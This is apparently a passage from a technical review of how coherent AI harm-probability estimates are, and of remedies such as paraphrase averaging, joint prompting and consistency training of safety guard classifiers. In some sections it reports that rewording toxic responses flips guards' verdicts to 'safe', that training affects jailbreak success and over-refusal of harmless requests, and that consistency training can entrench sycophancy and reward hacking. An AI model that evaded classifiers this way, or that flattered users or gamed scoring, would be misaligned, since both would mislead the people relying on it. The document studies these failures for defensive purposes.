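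| Model | Mean absolute residual | Wording noise | Persistent incoherence | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
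| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 1,100 |

The residual, noise and persistence are in log-odds, and an asterisk marks persistence that is statistically distinguishable from zero. If harm estimates had residuals of these sizes, a residual of 0.37 could mean a direct answer of 0.10 and a sum of 0.14, which fall on opposite sides of a refusal threshold of 0.12. With a residual of 0.08, the sum would be 0.107, and both values would lead to the same decision.

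Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual but need different treatment. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging over wordings should remove much of the problem. Gemini's stay away from zero across wordings, so averaging won't help. DeepSeek is almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few, a pattern its mean residual doesn't show. In most models, the part of the residual that persisted across wordings varied from item to item, with little shared bias, so an operator could not remove it by adding the same correction to every estimate. These results come from 83 cases and have wide margins of error.

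The mean residual depended heavily on the kind of question. On synthetic items that stated every probability, it didn't exceed 0.055 for any model. On claims with several linked parts and only verbal descriptions such as "usually", it reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A harm estimate resembles the second kind, since nobody gives the network the probability that an asker is malicious.

Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens (the units of text a model generates before it answers), but those models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that led to more reasoning gave answers that were neither more nor less coherent. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. A long chain of reasoning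 is therefore no evidence that an estimate is coherent. The comparison covers only the natural variation at one effort setting per model, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from raising the setting.

### What a check can cover

The linear program is easy to solve for three worlds, but the number of worlds can double with every new fact. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no facts allow about a million worlds, and fifty allow about 10^15. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the solving time is polynomial in the number of worlds and events. It can still grow exponentially with the number of facts, because the number of worlds does.

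Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that checking coherence is NP-complete. A coherent distribution is quick to verify once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem stays this hard even if each statement mentions at most two facts, a restriction that makes the ordinary true-or-false version easy. Their proof encodes the problem of colouring a map with three colours. Each region has probability 1/3 of being each colour, and neighbouring regions have probability 1 of differing. These probabilities are coherent exactly when three colours are enough, and deciding that is known to be hard.

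Real lists of questions are often easier. The same paper gives a polynomial-time method for statements about at most two facts whose links form a tree (no closed loops), so an engineer who can arrange the harm questions that way avoids the difficulty. For other lists, *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) describes column generation, which starts with a handful of worlds and repeatedly uses a logic solver to find another world that would improve the solution, until the answers fit or no such world exists. A coherent set of k answers never needs more than k + 1 worlds with positive probability, so the final table can be small, but the search can still be slow in the worst case.

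Another option is to check only small groups of questions. Dragonevskiy shows that the total work is polynomial when the group size is fixed. A list of 100 questions contains 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight worlds. The largest profit in any group is a lower bound on the profit for the whole list. If it is positive, the estimates are incoherent, but they may still be incoherent if it is zero.

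All of this assumes a finite list of questions. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, considers whether one joint distribution could produce the conditional probabilities that a network computes in both directions, for example the probability of harm given intent and the probability of intent given harm.

For two yes-or-no variables, coherence requires only that the odds ratio be the same in both directions. In the intent example, the odds of harm are 1 given malice and 1/999 otherwise, a ratio of 999. The odds of malice given harm, divided by the odds of malice given no harm, must also equal 999, however common malice is. If a network estimates the probability of malice as 0.5 given harm and 0.01 given no harm, its ratio is 99, so no joint distribution fits its estimates.

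When the variables are long strings, as in a language model, there are exponentially many such equations to check. Emerson proves that checking compatibility is then co-NP-complete if no probability is zero. One failed equation quickly proves incompatibility, but no known method quickly rules out all failures. If zeros are allowed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe is harder still. The result covers circuits that can simulate common neural networks, so having the weights does not make the check easy in general. A particular network may still be easy to check, for instance because its design forces coherence. For an ordinary network, a developer can certify coherence on a stated list of questions but has no practical general method for certifying it on every possible request.

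### Faulty readouts

An incoherence score also reflects any errors in how the software obtains the probabilities. Dragonevskiy read probabilities from the first token of a model's answer and found three such errors. A Cyrillic letter used as an answer option matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which inverted answers and forced a rerun. The template for a model's reasoning mode occupied the position where the answer should have been. Answers in a format with numbered choices barely correlated with those in the other formats. A filter that required at least half of the probability to fall on valid answers caught none of these errors. Dragonevskiy found them by comparing the probabilities assigned to the same statement across formats.

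Written answers can also be misread, because some models in Potash's study gave the probability first and then an explanation containing other numbers. Applying consistent rules for picking out the answer changed the readings of 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers, and Potash checked each one by hand.

Other gaps affect users but don't show that a model holds contradictory beliefs. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that sort texts into categories. It compared the probability of each broad category with the sum for the specific labels inside it. The average disagreement was 0.22 to 0.35 for Jev and 0.42 to 0.69 for Laya, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But the broad and specific questions had different instructions and numbers of options. Laya's software rescales its probabilities by an amount that depends on the number of options,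 so some of its gap may come from the rescaling. Changing the role assigned to a model can have a similar effect, so Andrews recommends using one role, such as "you are a forecaster", for each batch of questions.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's underlying belief from many different responses. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power, but in weak models it had much less.

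A faulty summary can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Dragonevskiy's main measure was the median profit over several kinds of check, and for a model with 7 billion parameters it was 0.0001. Yet when two question formats gave different probabilities for the same statement, the average profit was 0.064, and for 13% of statements it was above 0.25. The median was still low because the model was almost certain of nearly every answer, right or wrong, and probabilities near 0 or 1 satisfy many of the rules automatically. Reporting each rule separately, together with the worst cases, avoids this problem. It also helps to include some questions that supply every number needed, as Potash did, because a large residual on those is a reason to check the software before blaming the model's judgement.

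## Averaging over paraphrases and asking related questions together

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still make its harm estimates more coherent in two ways. The operator can ask each question in several wordings and average the answers, which reduces the variation caused by wording. They can also put all related questions into one prompt, so the model can make its answers consistent with each other as it writes them.

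### Building a paraphrase ensemble

The operator writes several wordings of a question, discards any that change its meaning, asks the model each remaining version in a fresh session, and averages the resulting probabilities. Each version needs its own session because a model that has its earlier answer in context may repeat it.

The paraphrases vary only the software's question about the request, so the operator can write the list once, check it by hand and reuse it for every request. If a model writes the list, a different model should check it. The check should come before anyone sees the answers, because throwing out wordings that give odd answers would hide the disagreement that the ensemble is supposed to average out.

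Paraphrasing alone may vary the prompt too little. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases left a model's estimates largely stable, but changing the order of the evidence shifted them. If the prompt includes background material about a request, the ensemble should also vary the order of that material.

### How much incoherence averaging removes

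Potash treats each residual (the log-odds gap between a direct answer and the sum calculated from its parts) as a fixed amount for that item plus an error that changes with the wording. If the errors are independent across wordings, averaging over k of them divides the variance of the error by k and leaves the fixed amount alone:

expected squared residual = persistence² + noise²/k

Potash's figures for two models, put into this formula, give the following root-mean-square residuals:

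| Model | Noise | Persistence | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 | No limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With one wording, the two models have almost the same residual. Averaging over nine wordings cuts GLM's residual by about 60% and Gemini's by about 40%, and GLM's residual with three wordings is already as low as Gemini's with nine. If harm estimates behaved the same way and the direct answer was 0.10, a residual of 0.57 could put the sum at 0.16, while a residual of 0.21 would put it at 0.12.

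The formula also shows when to stop adding wordings. From the fourth wording on, Gemini's persistent incoherence is larger than its remaining noise, so more wordings help little. GLM doesn't reach that point until the 24th. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) makes the related suggestion that a forecaster with little bias but more noise may be attractive if its forecasts can be averaged. An operator would need a pilot test with several wordings to find out whether its model is more like Gemini or GLM.

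These numbers are rough. Potash's 95% intervals for persistence run from 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini and from 0 to 0.25 for GLM, so the difference between the two models could be much smaller. Assuming independence is also optimistic. If all the wordings come from one template, they may share an error that averaging cannot remove.

### Why the average and not the maximum

Averaged answers are never more incoherent than the answers to the separate wordings are on average. Some set of bets guarantees the most profit against the averaged answers. Changing the wording changes only the prices of the tickets, because what they pay depends only on what happens. The profit these bets guarantee at the average prices is therefore the average of what they would guarantee at each wording's prices, with losses counted as negative. The best bets against any single wording guarantee at least as much as these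 bets would against it. Andrews and Sarkar state this more briefly by saying that the largest guaranteed profit is a convex function of the answers.

Suppose two wordings give these probabilities for H and its negation N:

| | H | N | Sum | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| Second wording | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.035 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.005 |
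| Maximum | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.035 |

Averaging works well here because one sum is too low and the other too high. If both had been too high, their errors would not have cancelled. The small remaining gap can still affect a decision. If software refuses when the harm estimate exceeds 0.12, it will refuse if it reads H, which is 0.13, but answer if it subtracts N from 1, which gives 0.12.

Taking the highest estimate from any wording can make coherent answers incoherent, even though it seems cautious. For example, one wording might give 0.09 and 0.01 for the two routes to injury, and another 0.01 and 0.09, with H at 0.10 both times. Each set is coherent, and so is their average. The maxima are 0.09 for each route and 0.10 for H, so the routes add up to 0.18, which is more than H. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about 0.03 for each route, or 0.06 together, which is less than H. To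 keep coherent sets coherent, the operator has to average the probabilities themselves. The formula above describes averages of log-odds, so it is then an approximation.

The maximum also grows with the number of wordings. If the log-odds of the harm estimates are normally distributed across wordings, centered on the log-odds of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of three estimates will typically be about 0.14 and the highest of nine about 0.19. Adding wordings would cause refusals even though the model's underlying estimate had not changed. An operator who wants more caution can average the estimates and lower the refusal threshold, which has a known and constant effect.

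### Repeating a question and rewording it

Repeating a question in the same words is easier, but it helps only if the answers vary. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five answers from GPT-OSS-120B to identical questions about stock returns, and the guaranteed profit fell only modestly, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt did change the model's answers, so it doesn't ignore wording.

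Averaging repeated runs helped more in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast 1,587 events, along with negations, partitions and other related questions that another model had written. Averaging ten runs of each question improved the Brier score by 6.6%. The squared difference between 1 and the summed probabilities of a question and its negation fell by 76%, but the same measure for partitions fell by only 21%.

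The runs varied more in this case, probably because each could search differently. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) lists retrieval as one source of variation between runs of a forecasting system, along with random word choice and small differences in how the hardware computes the answer.

The formula for wordings also applies to repeated runs, where it can be used to estimate the persistent error that would remain however many runs were averaged. If the runs are independent, this is about 15% of the squared negation error in a single run and about 76% of the squared partition error.

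A likely reason is that models give possibilities too high a probability when asked about them one at a time. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested the text classifier Jev with a separate yes-or-no question for each of three labels, exactly one of which applied. The average probability was 0.380 when it should have been one third, so the three summed to 1.14. If separate questions about routes to injury produce the same bias, averaging over paraphrases will not bring the sum of the routes' probabilities down to the probability of H.

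For a fixed number of calls, new wordings are the better buy. With k wordings asked n times each, the variance that remains is

wording variance/k + sampling variance/(k × n)

The second term depends only on the total number of calls, while the first shrinks only when k grows. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this trade-off with 12 answers per trivia question from GPT-3.5. They measured how often a wrong answer came with more disagreement among the 12 than a right one did. The figure was 83.5% when all 12 answers came from one wording and 87.4% when they came from four wordings asked three times each. The benefit varied by model. Splitting the 12 answers over six wordings raised the figure from 79.2% to 83.6% for a chat version of Llama 2, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the version without chat training. These models are old, and the experiment didn't test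 whether the probabilities were coherent.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts on proofs. Using 12 different prompts gave more accurate and more consistent verdicts than repeating the best prompt 12 times. It also worked better than merging all 12 into a single prompt. But the prompts had the model look for different kinds of error, so they varied more than paraphrases do.

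Using several models adds variety only if the models disagree. The seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* had Brier scores from 0.506 to 0.546 on football matches, and averaging their forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047 because the forecasts were so similar.

### Asking everything in one prompt

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock's next-day return into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell to about the size of rounding error. Pairing each event with its complement also made the answers more coherent than asking separately, but pairing events with no such direct link made them less coherent, so the presence of other questions was not enough to produce the improvement.

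Joint questioning sometimes also improves accuracy. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) asked a Gemma model about dice rolls. When the prompt included both an event and its complement and told the model to reason first, the two probabilities almost always summed to 1 and were closer to the truth than separate answers. Because the study introduced joint questioning and reasoning together, some of the gain may have come from the reasoning. Dice probabilities can also be calculated exactly, while harm estimates require judgement, so the result may not carry over.

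On real forecasts, improving coherence did not always improve accuracy. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 its own initial forecasts for each group of related questions, listed every rule as a formula, and asked for a revised set. The revised forecasts broke no rules, but their Brier score was 4.0% worse. This prompt left out the reasoning behind the initial forecasts, including what the web searches had found. In another test, they gave GPT-5.1 that reasoning for the whole group but had it revise only one forecast per call. The Brier score improved by 5.8%, while violations of the partition and negation rules fell by just 18%. The evidence seems to have made the forecasts more accurate, while writing all the numbers together under explicit rules seems to have made them coherent.

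A model can also satisfy the rules by subtracting one probability from 1 to get the other. If it writes 0.10 for H first, it can write 0.90 for N without estimating N separately. If it starts with 0.85 for N, it can write 0.15 for H in the same way. Both pairs are coherent, but with a threshold of 0.12 they lead to opposite decisions. Asking the joint question several times with the events in different orders, then averaging the results, would reduce this dependence on order. If each set of probabilities is coherent, the average is coherent too.

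Contradictions between separate answers are a useful warning of error, and joint questioning can remove them. In all seven of Potash's models, items with larger residuals tended to have less accurate direct answers. In the five models with more than a handful of large residuals, the average error on items with large residuals was 2.6 to 4.8 times the error on nearly coherent ones. When a model makes its answers agree as it writes them, the error may still remain. An operator could keep the warning by also asking a sample of the questions separately.

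Estimates that are coherent within one response can also conflict with those in another. In an example from Joy, Jev divided its probability among 50 specific labels and gave "distance" 0.83. When asked separately about broad categories, it gave "numeric", which includes distance, only 0.71. A harm estimate from a joint prompt can similarly conflict with one that another part of the system obtained separately.

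### When different models answer different parts

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied systems in which no single model sees all the questions, because a separate specialist model estimates the probability of each possible outcome. In one case, four specialists each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest IPO of a US AI start-up in 2026, and their estimates summed to 2.50.

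Kotawala tried three remedies and measured the Euclidean distance from each set of answers to the nearest coherent set:

| Remedy | Mean distance before | Mean distance after | Sets still above 0.05 | Sets made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each specialist web search results | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% | 67% |
| Tell each specialist about the partition | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| Have another model revise all the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |

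The first two rows cover 30 sets of questions and the third covers 100. Kotawala concludes that all three remedies fail, which is right if a remedy must make every set coherent, but only web search failed on average. The revising model removed 87% of the mean distance from coherence. The two remedies other than web search did most of their damage to sets that were already within 0.05 of coherence, so an operator could apply them only to sets that start further away.

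These results are compatible with the near-perfect coherence that Andrews and Sarkar found, because their model wrote all 14 numbers itself. A specialist controls only one number, so it cannot make the total correct by itself, even when given the rule. Suppose three specialists each answer 0.5 and then see the others' answers. If each assumes that the other two will keep their answers, all three change to 0, and the total goes from 1.5 to 0. In a separate test on 20 sets, Kotawala showed the specialists the full list of outcomes, the rule and each other's first answers. The mean distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no set became coherent.

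The revising model wrote all the numbers but had to infer the rules from the text. Yuan and colleagues stated the rules explicitly, and GPT-5.1 broke none of them. Kotawala also got the best language-model results by giving one model control of the final answer. A planner that could question specialists and then submit the whole set reduced the mean distance to below 0.01, and a stronger reasoning model left no incoherence in 200 trials.

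Using one model for every specialist doesn't make the answers fully coherent if each comes from a separate session. With four independent runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the distance remained, depending on the type of rule. Turning off random word choice didn't solve the problem, and it made the answers less coherent for negations and disjunctions. The model then repeats itself exactly, including any error the wording caused.

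### What each option costs in calls

For n related questions and k wordings, the options need the following numbers of calls:

| Option | Calls | With n = 4 and k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each question once | n | 4 |
| Paraphrase ensemble | n × k | 36 |
| One joint prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Joint prompt in k wordings or orders, averaged | k | 9 |
| Specialists told about the partition | n | 4 |
| Specialists and a revising model | n + 1 | 5 |
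| Planner that questions specialists | 4.8n to 6.7n | 19 to 27 |

Web search adds one search per specialist. Kotawala's own remedy calculates the coherent set of answers nearest to those given, and needs no calls beyond the original n.

At the average cost per call in Potash's study, the 36 calls in a paraphrase ensemble would come to about $0.09 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.60 with Grok 4.7. The GPT figure is based on a half-price batch rate, which a service that must respond immediately could not use. The calls can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one.

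Most requests probably don't need the full ensemble. If the first harm estimate is 0.001 and the refusal threshold is 0.12, the log-odds would have to rise by 4.9 to change the decision, about ten times the wording noise Potash measured for Gemini. An operator could use the extra wordings only for estimates near the threshold, if a pilot test on harm questions shows noise of a similar size.

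## Training a harm classifier to score paraphrases alike

A paraphrase ensemble needs extra model calls for every request. Consistency training does the extra computation once, in a single round of training that penalises the model for answering differently to inputs that mean the same thing. The model then needs only one call per text. The tests closest to harm estimation used guard models, which predict labels rather than harm.

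The idea of training a model to treat paraphrases alike is older than chat models. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trace it to consistency regularisation, a way of learning from unlabelled data. Xie and colleagues used this in 2020 to train a model to give the same prediction for an example and an altered copy. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 fill-in-the-blank phrasings of 38 factual relations to test language models. Every model was inconsistent across the phrasings, and they proposed a training method that improved consistency.

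### How far wording moves a guard's verdict

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) applied the method to guards that judge a chat model's responses. The guard's score is the probability that a response is safe, the reverse of a harm estimate. In the paper's opening example, a guard gives "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With the cut-off at 0.5, the guard classifies the second refusal as unsafe.

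They tested a smaller and a larger version of three open guards: LLaMA Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, responded to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset built for detecting hate speech, and then rephrased its own responses. The label flip rate is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Before training, it depended heavily on the score of the original response:

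| Score of the original | Label flip rate, range over six guards |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less (confidently unsafe) | 36–75% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24–83% |
| 0.75 or more (confidently safe) | 0.06–0.8% |

Rewording a response often flipped the classifier's confident "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but almost never flipped its confident "safe" verdicts. Flips from "unsafe" to "safe" are more dangerous because the classifier then misses some wordings of a toxic response.

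The flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases the tester tries. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, ten paraphrases would produce a flip rate of 40%. A flip also doesn't show which verdict was right, so *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which tests guards with retrieved documents added to their input, counts flips that correct an error separately from flips that cause one.

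Other tests confirm that style affects the verdicts of guards and safety judges. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), retelling responses as stories made the judges less accurate, while bullet points made them slightly more accurate. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of its instructions, and the measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24 percentage points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning. This changed 7.6% of Gemini Flash's verdicts, beyond those that change when the same question is repeated, but had no such effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some newer models may therefore need this training much less than others.

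### The training loop

The method of Pinneri and Louizos has four steps and uses no human labels:

1. Build a paraphrase set. A language model rewrites each response with instructions to preserve its meaning and tone.
2. Filter the set. A language model rejects rewrites that change the meaning, and the researchers select sets partly by how much the guard's scores vary.
3. Compute a common target p̂ from the guard's scores p_1, …, p_n for the n texts in the set.
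4. Adjust the guard's weights to reduce the average distance from the target:

loss = (1/n) Σ_i |p_i − p̂|

This is an L1 loss, so doubling a score's distance from the target doubles its penalty. Outliers therefore have less influence than under a squared loss, which would quadruple the penalty. The procedure recomputes the target from the guard's current scores throughout training.

The filter is a weak point. Qwen judged its own paraphrases, and the researchers checked its judgments on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Counting only verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 or more raised this to 83%, but Qwen then accepted only 14.5% of the truly similar pairs.

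Every false paraphrase in a set trains the guard to ignore a real difference between sentences. One of the paper's example pairs is "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country". LLaMA Guard 8B scored these 0.50 and 0.02 before training, and 0.19 and 0.06 afterwards. The narrower gap counts as an improvement, but many moderators would consider the second sentence more hostile.

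### Mean, median or skew-aware target

The obvious targets are the mean and the median of the scores. Pinneri and Louizos propose a third, which depends on which side the outliers are on. They convert the scores to log-odds and find the quartiles Q1, Q2 (the median) and Q3. The skew is then

(Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

A positive skew means that a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, and the target drops to, for example, the 25th percentile. With a negative skew it rises to the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it sits slightly below the middle, at about the 40th percentile. Here are three invented sets of five scores:

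| Safety scores | Skew | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | −0.71 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

For the first set, the log-odds are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 2.20 and 2.94. The quartiles are the second, third and fourth values, so the skew is (−0.85 + 2.20 + 0.81) / 3.04 = 0.71. The target is the 25th percentile, −0.85, or a score of 0.30. The guard rejects three of these five texts, but using the mean score of 0.55 as the target would train it to pass all five.

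In the experiments, training toward the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but partly by pushing scores toward "safe". In some models, no text remained in the confidently unsafe range. Training toward the mean also lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, by a relative 0.7% for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training toward the median lowered it by a relative 0.6% and 1.5%, while the skew-aware target raised it by about 2.8% and 2.4%, also in relative terms. A low flip rate is therefore poor evidence of a good guard unless the guard also stays accurate.

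The skew-aware rule isn't always cautious. In the second set, its target of 0.70 is higher than both the mean and the median. If the two low scores came from the only wordings in which the guard detected the harm, training would train the guard to miss it in those wordings too. Without labels, the method cannot determine whether the outliers or the majority are right. Applying the rule to harm estimates also requires reversing the percentiles, because higher harm estimates are more cautious.

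Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead choose the target by reliability. They point out that a penalty on the performance gap between two versions of a task can shrink the gap by making performance on the better version worse. Their method uses versions with checkable answers, such as multiple-choice questions, as the reference, and lets the penalty change performance only on the open-ended versions. They trained chat models, not classifiers, but a developer could apply a similar method to harm estimates by testing several wordings on labelled cases and using the one with the best Brier score as the target.

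### What the training changed

The main result of Pinneri and Louizos is that training with the skew-aware target cut the flip rate across paraphrases by about 58%, from 36.1% to 14.9% when averaged over the three score ranges. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, or about 2.5% in relative terms.

That average is hard to interpret, because a text can move from one range to another without its verdict becoming any steadier. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all the log-odds by a positive constant, which never changes their sign, so it changes no verdicts at the 0.5 cut-off. Yet it cut the average flip rate for ShieldGemma 9B from 29.8% to 1.1%, while consistency training cut it only to 15.7%.

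The paper also reports flip rates for texts on either side of 0.5, and temperature scaling can't affect these rates. The table gives them before and after training, along with the guard's accuracy and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

| Guard | Flips, scored unsafe (%) | Flips, scored safe (%) | Accuracy (%) | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 79 to 37 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 68.7 to 72.0 | 28 to 19 |
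| LLaMA Guard 8B | 59 to 50 | 0.5 to 1.6 | 72.5 to 74.5 | 26 to 18 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67 to 47 | 4.3 to 3.6 | 79.9 to 79.8 | 5 to 9 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80 to 65 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 80.8 to 82.9 | 9 to 13 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64 to 34 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 48.0 to 49.1 | 48 to 42 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59 to 36 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 47.7 to 49.1 | 48 to 44 |

The flip rate among texts scored unsafe fell in every guard, from an average of 68% to 45%. Among texts scored safe, it rose in five of the six guards, from an average of 1.6% to 2.6%. If the share of texts scored unsafe stays the same, these averages imply fewer flips overall only when that share is above about 4%. A service that receives mostly harmless text could therefore end up with more flips than before, although fewer of them would let toxic text through.

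Training had mixed effects on safe texts in unfamiliar styles. The researchers restyled responses as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk, none of which appeared in training. A flip occurs when a guard accepts a response in one wording and blocks it in another. After training, flips among confidently unsafe texts fell in all six guards. Among confidently safe texts, they rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for LLaMA Guard 8B, from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B, and from 13.3% to 17.0% for LLaMA Guard 1B. They fell for the other three guards, with the largest drop for Granite Guardian 2B, from 49.4% to 30.3%.

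Pinneri and Louizos take the gain in accuracy as a sign that the guards learned more about meaning, but training may just have made them stricter, because the skew-aware target often lies below the middle of the scores. Moving an untrained guard's cut-off would have the same effect. Comparing the trained guard with an untrained one at its best cut-off would show how much of the gain remains. The ShieldGemma models were right less often than a coin toss before and after training, so making their verdicts steadier is of little use.

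The training shrank the calibration gap by about a third for LLaMA Guard but widened it for both Granite models, which had started with the smallest gaps. Temperature scaling, which needs labelled data, then brought the gap down to about 12 points for LLaMA Guard and 5 for Granite Guardian 8B. The scaling changes every score except 0.5, so an operator with a threshold of 0.12 would have to reset it.

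The training took little compute. It ran on a single graphics processor with at least 32 GB of memory, made four passes through the data and changed only small add-on matrices, though the developer still needs access to the original weights. The extra loss can also lengthen training without improving consistency. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), adding one to a classifier of user intentions made training take 3.4 times as long, and consistency on the main test stayed at 89%. The classifier's ordinary training already grouped examples with the same label.

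### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A model can satisfy a consistency loss perfectly by giving every input the same answer. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. When they penalized only disagreement between paraphrases, the model learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy dropped to chance.

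They prevented the collapse with a calibration anchor, a training term that scores the model's probabilities against known truths. For a question q, a paraphrase q′ and the correct answer y, the full loss was

loss = disagreement(q, q′) + λ × [−ln p(y | q) − ln p(y | q′)]

This version used 500 labelled pairs and a weight λ of 1. It cut the flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. On X-rays from another dataset, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%. An anchor for harm estimates would need records of whether harm followed, which are much harder to collect than labels for X-rays.

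Even without collapse, consistency training can reinforce an error that a model makes in every wording. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave language models deliberate faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but usually increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Training that matched the model's internal activations across prompts lowered the rate of reward hacking by 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthened the sycophantic answers because they were similar across prompts, whereas the reward hacks varied. Similarly, if a guard underrates a type of harm in every wording, training it to score paraphrases alike does not correct the error.

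Irpan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training only on harmful requests that the model already refused in plain form. They taught chat models to respond to a disguised version of a request as they would to the plain one. On one test set, the share of disguised requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, the model also refused harmless requests that looked dangerous more often. It answered 75.5% of them, compared with 88.3% after a version of the training that matched activations, but that version blocked far fewer attacks.

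When a model writes out its answers, it also matters whether the training responses are fixed in advance. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed responses with ones that the model generated as it learned. Training on fixed responses reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 11.2%, and training on generated ones reduced them to 8.1%. Fixed responses also lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, a loss that generated ones largely avoided. A guard that outputs a single score has no long response to memorise, so the choice of responses probably matters most for harm estimates that a chat model reaches by reasoning.

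### The other constraints

Agreement across paraphrases is only one constraint. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a general training objective that scores groups of answers by how they should relate. Having the same meaning is one such relation, and contradiction and entailment are others that need their own terms in the objective. A model trained to agree perfectly across paraphrases could still give serious injury (H) a probability of 0.10 and no serious injury (N) a probability of 0.85 in every wording, and these sum to 0.95 instead of 1.

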